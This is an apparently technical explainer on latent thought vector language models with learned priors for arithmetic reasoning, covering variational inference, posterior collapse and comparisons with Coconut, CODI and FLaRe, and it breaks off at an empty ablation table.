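# Latent thought vectors with a learned prior in language-model reasoning

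## Background on written reasoning and latent variables

A latent thought vector is a list of numbers that a language model draws at random, or infers from a question, before writing a solution conditioned on that vector. The vector is meant to hold what to reason about, while the part of the model that produces text supplies the wording. Nearly all models of this kind so far are small, between 40 million and 8 billion parameters, and much of the evidence about them comes from grade-school arithmetic.

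A problem of that kind will serve as a running example. A shop receives 3 boxes of 12 pencils, and 5 of the pencils are broken. How many are usable? One pupil writes "3 × 12 = 36 pencils, and 36 − 5 = 31." Another writes "Three boxes with a dozen in each make 36 altogether; take away the 5 broken ones and 31 remain." Both pupils follow the same plan, finding the total and then subtracting, but they use almost entirely different words.

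### Writing one token at a time

A language model computes the probability of a text x by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), each given the tokens before it:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

The model writes by sampling a token, appending it to the text, and repeating. This process has no separate variable for the plan of the whole solution that could be sampled or revised, although the model may well represent a plan somewhere in its internal activations.

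In written chain-of-thought, the model generates a trace of intermediate steps token by token, then the answer. Because each token of the trace goes back in as input, the model gets more sequential computation than its fixed stack of layers allows in one pass. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes this as an increase in effective depth. The trace also serves as a scratchpad, since later steps can read an intermediate result such as "36" once the model has written it.

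Writing out reasoning steps can greatly improve accuracy. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) report in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* that GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) solved 41% of the GSM8K test of grade-school word problems after training on written solutions, and 13% after training on answers alone. GPT-4, which they prompted but did not train, scored 91% with written steps and 44% without. These models are old, so the figures are useful only for showing the size of the gap. Written steps also take time. Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) found in an earlier comparison, in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, that GPT-2 Small answered GSM8K questions with written steps at 8% of its speed without them.

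This procedure has trouble with early mistakes. If the model starts the pencil problem with "3 + 12", every later token is conditioned on those tokens, and the sampler never replaces them. The model can still write "no, that should be 3 × 12", but only if its training has made such a correction reasonably probable. Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Inference-Time Rethinking with Latent Thought Vectors for Math Reasoning* that standard chain-of-thought commits "irrevocably" to each token. They offer this claim as motivation and do not test it. It is true of the tokens, but a later correction can still change the conclusion.

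Hao and colleagues have some evidence from ProsQA, a synthetic task in which the model must find a path through a network of logical statements from one concept to another. GPT-2, trained to write out the path, often made a wrong choice early and then either invented a link or finished at the wrong concept. This result comes from one small model on one artificial task, so we can't infer from it how often a current reasoning model recovers from a bad start.

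### The plan as a latent variable

A latent variable is a quantity in a probabilistic model that is not observed in the data. In the pencil problem, the text x is observed and the plan z is latent. The model then needs a prior and a decoder. The prior, p(z), gives the probability of each plan before any text is observed. The decoder, p(x|z), still generates the text token by token, but each token now depends on z as well as on the earlier tokens. *Optimus* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a two-level process in which z determines the high-level meaning and the decoder fills in syntax and word choice.

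This example uses made-up numbers and only two plans. Plan A, with prior probability 0.8, is to multiply and subtract. Plan B, with prior probability 0.2, is to count two full boxes as 24 and add the 7 good pencils in the third, assuming all the broken ones are there. The decoder produces the first pupil's exact sentence with probability 0.01 under plan A, since there are many other ways to word the same thing, and 0.0005 under plan B.

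The marginal likelihood is the probability of the text averaged over all plans: 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.0005 = 0.0081. The posterior, p(z|x), is the probability of each plan given the text. For plan A, it is 0.008 / 0.0081, or about 0.988. The two solutions share a plan in the sense that the second pupil's sentence would give a similar posterior.

A real thought vector is continuous and may have thousands of coordinates. The sum over plans becomes an integral, p(x) = ∫ p(z) p(x|z) dz, which is intractable when the decoder is a neural network. The posterior has p(x) in its denominator, so it is out of reach too. Variational inference gets around this by choosing a simpler distribution q(z), typically a Gaussian, to stand in for the posterior. It needs a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and uses the KL divergence:

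KL(q‖p) = E_q[log q(z) − log p(z)]

Here E_q means the average over draws of z from q. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, and swapping q and p generally changes its value. For any choice of q,

log p(x) ≥ E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z)‖p(z)).

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Its first term is high when q favours thoughts from which the decoder can reproduce the text. The second term penalises q for moving away from the prior. The two sides differ by exactly KL(q(z)‖p(z|x)). *Latent Space Energy-Based Model of Symbol-Vector Coupling for Text Generation and Classification* (Pang and Wu, 2021) uses this identity to define the bound. Improving q therefore moves it towards the true posterior, and improving the model's weights raises a lower bound on the probability of the training text.

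In the pencil example, log p(x) is −4.816, using natural logarithms. If q equals the prior, the KL term is zero and the ELBO is −5.204. If q puts all its weight on plan A, the KL term rises to 0.223, but the ELBO improves to −4.828, almost equal to log p(x).

These models often use an encoder, a decoder and cross-attention. An encoder is a network that maps its input to a vector, or to the mean and variance of a distribution over vectors. The decoder is the network that generates text given z. Cross-attention is a common way to connect z to the decoder. At each position, the decoder compares a query computed from the text with keys computed from z, then takes a weighted average of values also computed from z. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its value gets.

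### Three things called latent reasoning

The term "latent reasoning" covers at least three different designs, and results for one do not automatically carry over to another.

In the first, the latent variable is the written trace. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, start from the fact that a model's chance of answering correctly is a sum over every trace it might write. The prior is the model's ordinary distribution over traces given the question. The posterior gives more weight to traces that are likely to end in a correct answer. For q they use a second model that is given a hint of the answer while it writes. The formulas are the same as above, but the latent variable is discrete and a person can read each of its values. The two pupils' solutions would be two separate values, even though they share a plan.

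The second design is hidden-state feedback. A hidden state is the vector that the network computes at each position, and the network normally converts the last one into probabilities for the next token. Hao and colleagues' method, Coconut, skips this conversion and feeds the last hidden state back in as the next input. Training starts with full written traces. At each stage, the method replaces the first remaining written step with one or more of these fed-back states, called "continuous thoughts", until no written steps remain. The staged schedule comes from Deng, Choi and Shieber, whose method deleted the tokens without replacing them.

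CODI (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) does without the stages. It trains one network as both teacher and student. The teacher learns from the correct written trace followed by the answer, while the student produces six continuous thoughts and then the answer. A training penalty pulls the student's internal activations towards the teacher's at a single position, the colon in "The answer is:". With GPT-2, CODI scored 43.7% on GSM8K, against 44.1% for written chain-of-thought and 19.1% for answering directly. With a Llama model of 1 billion parameters, the gap to written reasoning was wider, at 55.6% against 61.6%. Both latent methods remain standard reference points. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses them as its two examples of latent reasoning, on models up to Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

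Neither Coconut nor CODI has a prior p(z) to measure how plausible a thought is. Shen and colleagues class both as deterministic, so a given question always leads to the same continuous thoughts, with no alternatives to sample. Hao and colleagues argue from their ProsQA experiments that one continuous thought can still hold several candidate next steps at once, and that the model narrows them down as it reasons.

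The third design, which is the subject of this report, makes z a continuous random vector with its own prior. A 2023 experiment by Deng and colleagues shows why a distribution might be useful. They trained a network to predict, from the question alone, the hidden states that a teacher model had while writing its steps. In their example, someone has 30 history books and 25 literature books, and the teacher might write the total as 30 + 25 or 25 + 30, which have different hidden states. A network trained to minimise squared error will predict the midpoint, which belongs to neither solution. When they let the network choose among several candidate states, accuracy on held-out problems rose from 11.2% to 20.2%. One of their suggestions for future work was to treat the model's internal reasoning as an unobserved latent variable, as the thought-vector models do.

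### From sentence autoencoders to thought vectors

The basic design is about a decade old. Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, built a variational autoencoder for sentences, with an encoder and a decoder trained together to maximise the ELBO and a standard Gaussian as the prior. The prior was meant to make points between the vectors of two good sentences decode to sensible sentences too. In an ordinary autoencoder, which has no prior, points midway between them decoded to things like "horses are to buy any animal". In nearly all straightforward training runs, however, q became equal to the prior, the KL term fell to zero, and the decoder ignored z. This failure, called posterior collapse, has remained a problem in the field. It happens because a good token-by-token decoder can predict text quite well without z. Bowman and colleagues phased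 in the KL term gradually and hid some of the preceding words from the decoder. Both measures helped the model use z, though it still did slightly worse than a plain language model on a standard language-modelling test.

Li and colleagues scaled this up with OPTIMUS, which joined a pretrained BERT encoder to a pretrained GPT-2 decoder and was trained on about 2 million Wikipedia sentences. It worked better when every decoder layer could attend to z than when z was only added to the word embeddings. Its prior was still a fixed Gaussian. Pang and Wu instead learned the prior, extending a 2020 model by Pang and others. In their model, a small network F reweights the Gaussian p₀, so that p(z) is proportional to exp(F(z)) · p₀(z). This makes regions of the latent space that correspond to real text more probable. Their experiments covered text generation, dialogue and classification, but not multi-step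 reasoning.

Pang and Wu also co-wrote the two papers that brought the idea to large-scale language modelling and then to reasoning. In February 2025, *Scalable Language Models with Posterior Inference of Latent Thought Vectors* (Kong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced Latent Thought Models, which kept a fixed Gaussian prior and found z for each text by gradient steps. The reasoning version (Kong and colleagues, February 2026) added a learned prior and was trained on arithmetic problems.

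### The GSM8K-Aug training set

Those arithmetic problems came from GSM8K-Aug, which Coconut and CODI also used. GSM8K has only about 7,000 training problems. Deng and colleagues enlarged it in 2023 with 80,000 prompts to GPT-4, each containing five random training problems and a request for five new ones in the same format. They then removed problems with broken formatting or a last equation that did not give the stated answer, which left about 378,000 of the 400,000 generated problems for training. Later papers give a slightly higher figure, probably because they count the original problems too. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) lists 385,620 training problems, 500 for validation, and the original GSM8K test set of 1,319.

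The filter is weak because a solution can be internally consistent and still wrong. *Clean GSM8K-AUG*, a cleaned third-party copy, still contains a problem about a runner who covers 25 miles in the first week and adds 5 miles a week for the next five weeks. The listed total is 50 miles, but the correct total is 225. One bad row doesn't measure the error rate, but it shows that some training traces teach faulty reasoning.

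The problems may also overlap with the test set, because GPT-4 wrote them and may have seen GSM8K's test questions. *INTACT* (2026) found no exact match between the training questions it used and any of its test questions, but an exact-match search would miss a reworded problem or the same problem with new numbers.

The format matters most for thought vectors. GSM8K-Aug comes in a natural-language version and an equation version, and work on latent reasoning mostly uses the equations. In the equation version, the pencil solution is 3*12=36 followed by 36-5=31, and both pupils' solutions become the same string. A typical trace is about 20 tokens long, compared with 59 in natural language. Equation solutions differ mostly in the choice and order of operations, so a model trained on them gets little practice at separating a plan from its wording, and a good score is weak evidence that it has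 learned to do so.

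## How the model divides into a prior over thoughts and a decoder over words

Kong and colleagues built their 2026 model around the split between plan and wording, even though they trained it on equation traces. The model is a joint distribution over a text x and a thought vector z:

p(x, z) = p(z) · p(x|z)

The prior and the decoder have separate weights, which are trained together. The text x includes both the question and the solution, so the prior is the same for every question. An inference procedure later takes the question into account by searching for thoughts under which the question's text is probable.

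### One sequence through the 2026 model

To write a text from nothing, the model first draws 64 noise tokens, together called z_0. Each token is a vector of independent Gaussian random numbers. The network's hidden size is 1,024, so if the noise tokens have that width too, z_0 contains 65,536 numbers.

A two-layer Transformer, U, converts the noise into 64 thought vectors, z = U(z_0). Kong and colleagues call U an encoder, a name that fits its architecture but not its input, which is noise rather than text. Its attention is bidirectional, so each of the 64 positions can draw on all the others. The thought vectors can therefore depend on one another even though the noise tokens are independent. For example, if one vector came to represent "multiply first", U could make another represent "then subtract".

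An eight-layer decoder then writes the text one token at a time. Every layer has cross-attention to z and self-attention to the recent text, but only to the last 64 tokens of it:

p(x|z) = ∏ₙ p(xₙ | z, xₙ₋₆₄, …, xₙ₋₁)

Suppose the decoder has just written 3*12=36 for the pencil problem. Its next token depends on those symbols, on any part of the question within the last 64 tokens, and on all of z, which stays the same for every token. U and the decoder together have 0.2 billion parameters, and Kong and colleagues trained both from scratch.

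### What the short window leaves to z

A decoder with access to the whole preceding text may have little use for z. *Variational Lossy Autoencoder* (Chen, Kingma and colleagues, 2016) explains why with an argument about message lengths. A sender transmits a text in two parts, first the thought and then whatever the thought leaves open. With an efficient code, the average message length is the negative of the ELBO, and the gap between log p(x) and the ELBO is the extra length that comes from using an inexact q.

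In the pencil example, putting all of q's weight on plan A adds 0.012 to the loss. A decoder that had no plans and gave the sentence its full probability directly would avoid this addition. In practice q is almost always inexact, so training favours ignoring z wherever the decoder can predict the text without it, which is one cause of posterior collapse. Chen and colleagues conclude that the decoder will model whatever it can predict from its own context, and z will encode only the rest.

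They then used this preference as a design tool. In an image model, a decoder with access to only a few neighbouring pixels can predict texture but not the shape of a whole object, so the shape has to come from z. A short context window has the same effect in a text model. The decoder can't use its context to link tokens more than 64 positions apart, so Kong and colleagues expect z to provide the link.

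But this argument divides information by distance, and long-range information is not the same as a plan. For example, a name that recurs every hundred tokens is long-range wording, while the step from 3*12=36 to 36-5=31 is reasoning that spans only a few tokens. Chen and colleagues note that a different restriction on the decoder would reverse the split. If the decoder could see only a thinned-out view of distant context, local detail would be left to z.

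The window is also not very tight for equation traces of about 20 tokens. When the decoder writes the twentieth token, its window still holds the other 19 and the last 45 tokens of the question, so it can follow its own working from beginning to end without z. The latent vector z mainly has to carry the opening of longer questions, which may well contain some of the numbers.

It is also unclear how strict the window is. The formula makes each token depend on exactly 64 predecessors. However, a common way to build such a window is to limit each layer's attention to 64 positions, which still lets information from earlier tokens pass through successive layers, from up to roughly 512 tokens back in an eight-layer decoder. Kong and colleagues write that the decoder cannot attend "directly" beyond 64 positions, which fits either version.

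### The 2025 design

Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used the same factorisation with different parts in their Latent Thought Models, which they trained on general web text. They describe the models in *Latent Thought Models with Variational Bayes Inference-Time Computation*, the final, retitled version of their first paper.

| | 2025 models | 2026 model |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | Fixed Gaussian | Gaussian noise passed through U |
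| Thought vectors | 24 to 96 in most runs, with a separate group for each layer | 64, described as one z for all layers |
| Decoder | 3 to 12 layers | 8 layers, after 2 in U |
| Window | 256 tokens | 64 tokens |
| Parameters | 38 to 76 million | 0.2 billion |
| Training text | OpenWebText | GSM8K-Aug, equation version |

The 256-token window was the smaller of the two relative to the text. Xie, in slides also titled *Latent Thought Models with Variational Bayes Inference-Time Computation*, gives a sequence length of 1,024 tokens, four times the window. At any moment, most of such a text is outside the decoder's window, whereas the 2026 model's window can hold much of a short maths problem.

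In the 2025 models, layer 1 of the decoder attended only to the first group of thought vectors, layer 2 only to the second, and so on. Kong and colleagues also tried a single set shared by all layers, and they report that the evidence "strongly" favoured separate groups. But the 2026 paper describes one z that every layer attends to, and does not explain the change. One guess is that the change was possible because U can now prepare the vectors before the decoder uses them.

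### Four kinds of prior

A fixed Gaussian has no weights to train. It treats all coordinates as independent, so any structure among thoughts has to come from the way the decoder uses them. It is also convenient. If q is a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ² in each coordinate, the KL term of the ELBO is

½ Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²),

summed over coordinates, which a computer can evaluate exactly.

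U in the 2026 model is a transport map, a network that carries one distribution to another. Drawing a thought from this prior takes one pass through U. Computing how probable a given z is would be harder, because it requires finding every z_0 that U sends to z or near it, and U has no built-in inverse. Kong and colleagues avoid this problem by placing q over z_0 instead of z. The KL term keeps the simple form above, and the gradient of the text's log-probability reaches z_0 by passing back through the decoder and U.

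An energy-based prior scores thoughts instead of producing them. In Pang and Wu's prior, the score F(z) reweights the Gaussian. If two thoughts are equally probable under the Gaussian and one scores 2 points higher, it becomes e², or about 7.4, times as probable as the other. F can be a small network because z has far fewer dimensions than the text it describes.

To train F, Pang and Wu follow the gradient

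E_q[∇F(z)] − E_p[∇F(z)],

taken with respect to F's weights. The first term raises the score of thoughts inferred from real text. The second lowers the score of thoughts drawn from the current prior. When F can no longer tell the two groups apart, the terms cancel. The trouble is that drawing a thought from this prior takes many steps. They use Langevin dynamics, which starts from some z and repeatedly moves it a little way uphill in log p(z), adding fresh random noise each time.

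None of these distributions depends on the question. To get a thought for the pencil problem, a model with one of these priors has to search for the posterior, p(z|x_q), which is proportional to p(z) · p(x_q|z). A question-conditioned prior is a network trained to supply such thoughts directly from the question. Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026), in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, built one in a system called FLaRe. They first trained an encoder to compress written traces into eight vectors of 512 numbers each. They then trained a language model with 1 billion parameters to produce such vectors from the question by flow matching, which moves random noise towards data in small steps.

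### When a learned prior is a deeper decoder

With a transport map, the line between prior and decoder is partly a matter of naming. The 2026 model gives a text the probability

p(x) = ∫ p(x | U(z_0)) · N(z_0; 0, I) dz_0,

where N(z_0; 0, I) is the standard Gaussian density. Now suppose we call z_0 the latent variable and count U as the first two layers of the decoder. The prior is then a fixed Gaussian, and the integral has not changed. Every text keeps the same probability. The ELBO stays the same too, because q was already a distribution over z_0.

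The two-plan example works the same way. Let z_0 be a single number drawn from a standard Gaussian, and let U return plan A when z_0 is above −0.84 and plan B otherwise. Since z_0 exceeds −0.84 in 80% of draws, U reproduces the original prior of 0.8 on plan A and 0.2 on plan B. We could equally call the standard Gaussian the prior and treat the comparison with −0.84 as the decoder's first step. The first pupil's sentence has probability 0.0081 under either description.

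Versions of this result have been known for a decade. Chen and colleagues noted that a prior made from an invertible network amounts to fixed noise with a deeper path through the decoder. *Improving Variational Inference with Inverse Autoregressive Flow* (2016) shows that a prior with dependent coordinates, paired with a q with independent coordinates, is equivalent to an independent prior paired with a more flexible q.

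A learned map can still help in practice, starting with the search for a thought. Inference takes gradient steps in z_0, and U maps each step to a change in z. If U maps most noise to thoughts that the decoder turns into sensible solutions, a search that stays among ordinary values of z_0 will also stay among sensible thoughts. The same search directly in z might drift into combinations that never occurred in training. Kong and colleagues mean this when they describe a learned "manifold" of valid reasoning patterns, though their experiments measure only the accuracy of the answers and not the shape of the space.

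A layer of the map U runs once over the 64 vectors, and every token of the text then uses the result, whereas a decoder layer has to run again for each new token. When the model writes, work that concerns the whole solution therefore takes less compute in U than in the decoder. This saving doesn't apply during inference, because U has to run again at every gradient step.

The other learned priors are harder to treat as part of the decoder. Pang and Wu's F changes how probable a thought is, but its output never enters the decoder. In FLaRe, training the encoder and its decoder fixes what each z means before the prior's training begins, so the prior learns to match existing targets. In the 2026 model, by contrast, U and the decoder are trained together, and nothing in their shared objective distinguishes U's output as "the thought" rather than another hidden layer.

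Kong and colleagues have differed across papers on whether a transport map is useful. In the first version of the 2025 paper, they mentioned trying one but kept the Gaussian. The final version omits this, calls the Gaussian a suitable starting point, and leaves learned priors to future work. In 2026, they write that the learned structure "proves critical" for refining a thought at test time, because gradient steps work better in a space that reflects valid reasoning. They report no comparison with the same model on a fixed Gaussian, so the claim has no direct support.

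Both accounts may be right. The 2025 experiments mostly tested prediction of web text, where two extra layers might well add little, while the 2026 claim is about searching for solutions to maths problems. It would help to replace U with two more decoder layers and a Gaussian prior, to test whether U is a good use of its parameters. A second comparison would keep the trained U but search in z instead of z_0. If accuracy fell, the likely reason would be the shape of the space.

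### Does z hold the plan or the wording?

Kong and colleagues borrow the division between plan and wording from Michael Ullman's 2004 model of human memory, in which declarative memory stores facts and events and procedural memory stores skills such as grammar. In their analogy, z corresponds to declarative memory and the decoder's weights to procedural memory. The analogy can only motivate the model's design, and Xie, one of the team, presents it in his slides under the heading "Motivation".

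The analogy describes training fairly well, since the algorithm adapts z quickly to each text and changes the weights slowly over many texts. The analogy describes the contents of z less well. In Ullman's model, vocabulary belongs to declarative memory, which would put the words in z and not in the decoder. The fact that 3 × 12 is 36 is as declarative as anything in the pencil problem, but it has to be stored in the model's weights.

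Maximising the likelihood does not produce the division either. Chen and colleagues point out that many models with different latent variables, or none, can define the same distribution over the data. The first pupil's sentence has probability 0.0081 in the model with two plans, but it could have the same probability in a model where z picks out the complete sentence, with prior probability 0.0081, and the decoder copies it. A model that ignores z could also give the sentence that probability. We can't tell from the training text alone which of these three models we have, because that depends on choices about the architecture and the data.

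The most direct evidence comes from the 2025 models and suggests that z encoded the wording of the text. Kong and colleagues inferred thought vectors for 200 passages of web text, then tried to regenerate each passage using the vectors for only some layers. In a 12-layer model with 96 vectors, accuracy rose to about 65% as they added the vectors for the first eight layers or so, then jumped to over 95% by the tenth. In a six-layer model with 24 vectors, adding the last layer's vectors raised accuracy from about 55% to 100%.

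Kong and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy, with meaning building up from lower to higher layers. In their example, a description of a coastal path, the words recovered correctly from the vectors for three layers are mostly fragments such as "the", "of" and "sea", while the vectors for all twelve layers let the model reproduce the passage word for word, including "swathes of purple". These vectors came from fitting the same passage, so they were bound to contain much of it. But the exact match suggests that they hold its wording as well as its gist, because the gist alone would have left the decoder free to choose other words.

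Another result from the paper suggests the same about thoughts inferred from a short prompt. The largest model continued 50-token openings about equally well whether it sampled each token or always took the most probable one, scoring 0.974 and 0.972 respectively on MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles human text. GPT-2-Medium scored 0.802 with plain sampling. Kong and colleagues infer that once z is fixed, next-token probabilities are highly concentrated, meaning the decoder has few likely choices of wording.

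The main argument for separation in the 2026 model is its accuracy on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic problems made by varying the wording and details of existing ones. The model solved 47% of them in a single pass, compared with 28% for the best comparison system. Kong and colleagues attribute the result to a thought vector that leaves out surface wording, but a decoder that had learned more reliable arithmetic would also explain it. A more direct test would be to infer z from both pupils' solutions and check whether the two vectors are closer to each other than to the vector for a similarly worded solution with a different plan.

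The size of z also matters, because a smaller z can hold less detail. Ouali and colleagues varied the number of vectors in FLaRe's code for a trace. The decoder reproduced 99.4% of unseen traces exactly with 32 vectors and 96.8% with 8. But the system answered only 25.4% of GSM8K questions correctly with 32 vectors, compared with 47.1% with 8. They attribute this to the prior, which is given only the question and has to generate every detail the code preserves. Shrinking the code further, by using 8 vectors of 256 numbers instead of 512, reduced accuracy to 42.7%.

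FLaRe's best code has 4,096 numbers. The z of the 2026 model has sixteen times as many if its vectors have the full hidden width, and the solutions it encodes are about 20 tokens long. Accounting for the text of the question takes some of this capacity, but z probably still has enough room for the solution's wording.

Besides the plan and wording, z may also need to hold the specific numbers. When Ouali and colleagues train their encoder and decoder, they replace 30% of the encoder's input tokens at random, add noise to half of the codes and blank out parts of them. They report that without this treatment, a generated thought close to the right code tends to keep the plan but may decode to different values. In the pencil problem, for example, the trace might still multiply and then subtract, but start from 3*14 and so reach a different answer.

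FLaRe's clearest separation of thought from wording comes from the training text, because people chose in advance what to encode. The encoder's input is a symbolic trace such as 3*12=36, which contains no wording, and this worked better than encoding the same solution in prose. To write a solution in English, the decoder receives z and the question, which supplies details such as pencils and boxes. The equation version of GSM8K-Aug also removes the wording from the solutions for the 2026 model, but the questions in x are still in prose.

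Another option is to write the preference into the objective, as Pang and Wu did for text categories such as the type of a remark in a dialogue. Their extra terms penalise z for carrying information about the text in general and reward it for carrying information about the category. Similar terms could reward a thought vector for identifying the plan of a solution, if someone could say which solutions share a plan. The equations in GSM8K-Aug, with the numbers replaced by placeholders, would be a natural starting point.

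### Trace-writing and answer-only decoders

The decoder of the 2026 model is a trace-writing decoder, which means that it writes out the equations and then the answer. Coconut and CODI have answer-only decoders. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) gives a common formula for the two methods, in which e₁ to e_K are the continuous thoughts and a is the answer:

p(a | x_q, e₁, …, e_K) = ∏ₘ p(aₘ | x_q, e₁, …, e_K, a₁, …, aₘ₋₁)

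For the pencil problem, all it writes is "31". The multiplication and the subtraction both have to take place before that, inside the network.

A trace-writing decoder can do some of the reasoning itself. If z encodes only "find the total, then subtract", the decoder can write 3*12=, work out 36, and use that result in the next equation. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that z contained a solution. An answer-only decoder has no scratchpad, but the network may still have learned a shortcut from the question to the answer that makes little use of the latent vectors.

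FLaRe compares two ways of getting an answer from the same thought, z. The network that generated z can write the answer directly from z and the question, or the separate decoder can write z out as a trace that ends with the answer. After the first stage of training, the direct answers were right on 55.3% of GSM8K questions and the decoded answers on 61.3%. A second stage, in which the model learned from its own successful thoughts, narrowed the gap to 59.1% against 62.6%. Ouali and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the decoder writing token by token, which lets it turn a slightly faulty z into a well-formed trace.

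When FLaRe's decoder writes a symbolic trace, z is its only input, so if the trace begins 3*12, z must have contained the 3 and the 12, or enough information to predict them. The 2026 model's decoder usually also has at least part of the question in its window, and could have copied the numbers from there.

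## Inferring the thought vector by gradient steps on each text

What z contains also depends on how the model finds it. Kong and colleagues use per-instance inference, in which the algorithm adjusts a Gaussian q over thoughts separately for each text, step by step, to raise that text's ELBO. It does this both in training and at test time. The more common choice, amortised inference, instead trains a single encoder that takes any text and outputs the mean and variance of q in one pass.

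### Fast steps for z, slow steps for the weights

The Gaussian q has a mean μ and a variance σ² for each coordinate of z. In a 2025 model with 24 thought vectors of 512 numbers each, that comes to 12,288 means and as many variances for every text. The 2026 model works the same way, except that its q covers the noise z_0, and U turns each draw into a thought. In that paper, Kong and colleagues start q from the prior, so in the simplest case every mean is 0 and every variance is 1. One step of inference then goes like this:

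1. Draw a standard Gaussian number ε for each coordinate and set z = μ + σε.
2. Run the decoder over the text with this z and add up the log-probabilities of the tokens. Subtract the KL term to get an estimate of the ELBO.
3. Compute the gradient of the estimate with respect to μ and σ, and move them uphill. Leave the weights alone.

The usual number of steps is 16.

Step 1 is the reparameterisation trick. Writing the draw as z = μ + σε puts all the randomness into ε, which doesn't depend on q, so z changes smoothly with μ and σ. If the program drew z straight from q, there would be no direct way to calculate how a slightly different μ would have changed the draw.

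Step 3 uses Adam, an optimiser that divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so a step rarely moves a coordinate by much more than the learning rate, even when the gradient is large. Kong and colleagues set this rate to about 0.3. That would be very high for network weights, but the coordinates of z have a standard deviation of 1 under the prior and may need to move by about that much. Sixteen steps can move a mean by up to about 4.8, and samples from a standard Gaussian almost never fall that far from zero.

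After these fast steps, the algorithm takes one slow step on the shared weights, with a learning rate of 0.0004, to raise the ELBO of the whole batch while each q stays fixed. The 2025 algorithm sets up new means and variances for every batch, so only the weights carry over from one batch to the next. The 2026 algorithm also updates U in the slow step. Kong and colleagues call this combination of fast and slow steps dual-rate learning, and compare it to a theory of the brain in which the hippocampus learns single experiences quickly and the neocortex learns general knowledge slowly.

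Stopping after a fixed number of steps can bias training. The slow step raises the ELBO rather than log p(x), and the two differ by the KL divergence from q to the posterior. Training can reduce that difference by favouring weights whose posteriors q can approximate well in that number of steps, even if other weights would make the text more probable. Kong and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias and study it by varying the number of steps.

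### A worked example in one dimension

Suppose z is a single number with prior N(0, 1). The "text" is also a single number, x, which the decoder draws from a Gaussian with mean z and variance 0.5. We observe x = 2.

This model has an exact solution. Averaged over z, x has mean 0 and variance 1.5, so log p(x) is about −2.46. The posterior is a Gaussian with mean 1.33 and variance 0.33. Its mean lies between the prior mean of 0 and the observed value of 2, and is closer to 2 because the decoder's variance is smaller than the prior's.

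For a q with mean μ and variance σ², the ELBO is

−0.572 − (2 − μ)² − σ² − ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²).

The first three terms are the average of log p(x|z) over thoughts drawn from q, which measures how well those thoughts explain x. The last is the KL term, which is zero when q is the prior. The ELBO is then −5.57, which is 3.12 below log p(x). This gap is the KL divergence from q to the posterior, and inference has to remove it.

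At the start, the ELBO has a slope of 4 in μ and −2 in σ, so the first step raises the mean and narrows the distribution. A real run would have only noisy estimates of these slopes. If ε is 0.5, then z is also 0.5, and log p(x|z) rises at a rate of 3 per unit of z. The estimated slope is then 3 for μ and 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 for σ. The estimate for σ has the wrong sign, but the average over many draws of ε is correct.

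The table follows 16 Adam steps on μ and log σ², using exact gradients, a learning rate of 0.3, and Adam's default settings otherwise. "Fit" is the average of log p(x|z).

| Step | Mean | Variance | Fit | KL term | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −5.57 | 0 | −5.57 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.74 | −4.20 | 0.07 | −4.27 |
| 5 | 1.39 | 0.27 | −1.22 | 1.25 | −2.47 |
| 10 | 1.91 | 0.18 | −0.76 | 2.27 | −3.03 |
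| 16 | 1.40 | 0.25 | −1.19 | 1.29 | −2.48 |
| Exact posterior | 1.33 | 0.33 | −1.35 | 1.10 | −2.46 |

The search is close to the optimum by step 5, but Adam's momentum then carries it past. At step 10, q fits x better than the exact posterior does, but the ELBO is worse because the KL term has almost doubled. The search then moves back toward the optimum, and after 16 steps only about 0.02 of the original gap of 3.12 remains.

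A real thought vector has thousands of coordinates that affect one another through the decoder, so 16 steps may not get nearly as close. Kong and colleagues wrote in 2026 that 16 steps are enough for convergence in their model, given its short window and moderate number of latent dimensions. In 2025 experiments on web text, however, results kept improving well beyond 16 steps.

### Why an encoder invites posterior collapse

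A small change to the example shows how a decoder can come to ignore z. Let the decoder draw x with mean b·z, where b is a learned weight. If b is 0, z has no effect. Suppose the data are 2 and −2, and training starts with b = 0.1.

An untrained encoder produces a q unrelated to x. Suppose it always outputs the prior. The decoder then receives pure noise as z, and the slope of the ELBO in b is −0.2, so training shrinks b towards zero. Per-instance inference would first fit q to each x using the current decoder, which moves the mean of q to 0.39 when x is 2 and to −0.39 when x is −2. These thoughts are weak but have the right sign, so the slope in b is now +1.34 and training makes the decoder depend more on z.

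Once b is close to zero, an encoder has trouble recovering because changing z hardly changes the probability of x. Almost all of the encoder's training signal then comes from the KL term, which pushes q towards the prior. When b is exactly zero, the prior is also the correct posterior, so the encoder has no error left to correct once q matches the prior.

Kong and colleagues give a similar explanation, blaming an initial mismatch between the encoder's output and the true posterior. They also point out that an encoder shares a fixed number of parameters among all texts, whereas per-instance inference gives each text its own. They think this makes an encoder more likely to take the "easy route" of reducing only the KL term.

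Per-instance inference can still collapse. If b starts at exactly zero, the search returns the prior too. Collapse can also occur when z has little to add to the decoder's predictions. If the data were 0.71 and −0.71, they would vary no more than the decoder's own noise, and the slope in b would be slightly negative even with fitted thoughts. Similarly, z has little to add when a text decoder can already predict each token from its context, so the short context window may matter as much as the inference method in preventing collapse.

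Kong and colleagues compared the options in an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a system to measure its effect. They scored samples by token entropy, which is low when a text repeats itself, and by generative perplexity, which is low when a larger model (GPT-2-XL) predicts the text well.

| Inference method | Parameters | Generative perplexity | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
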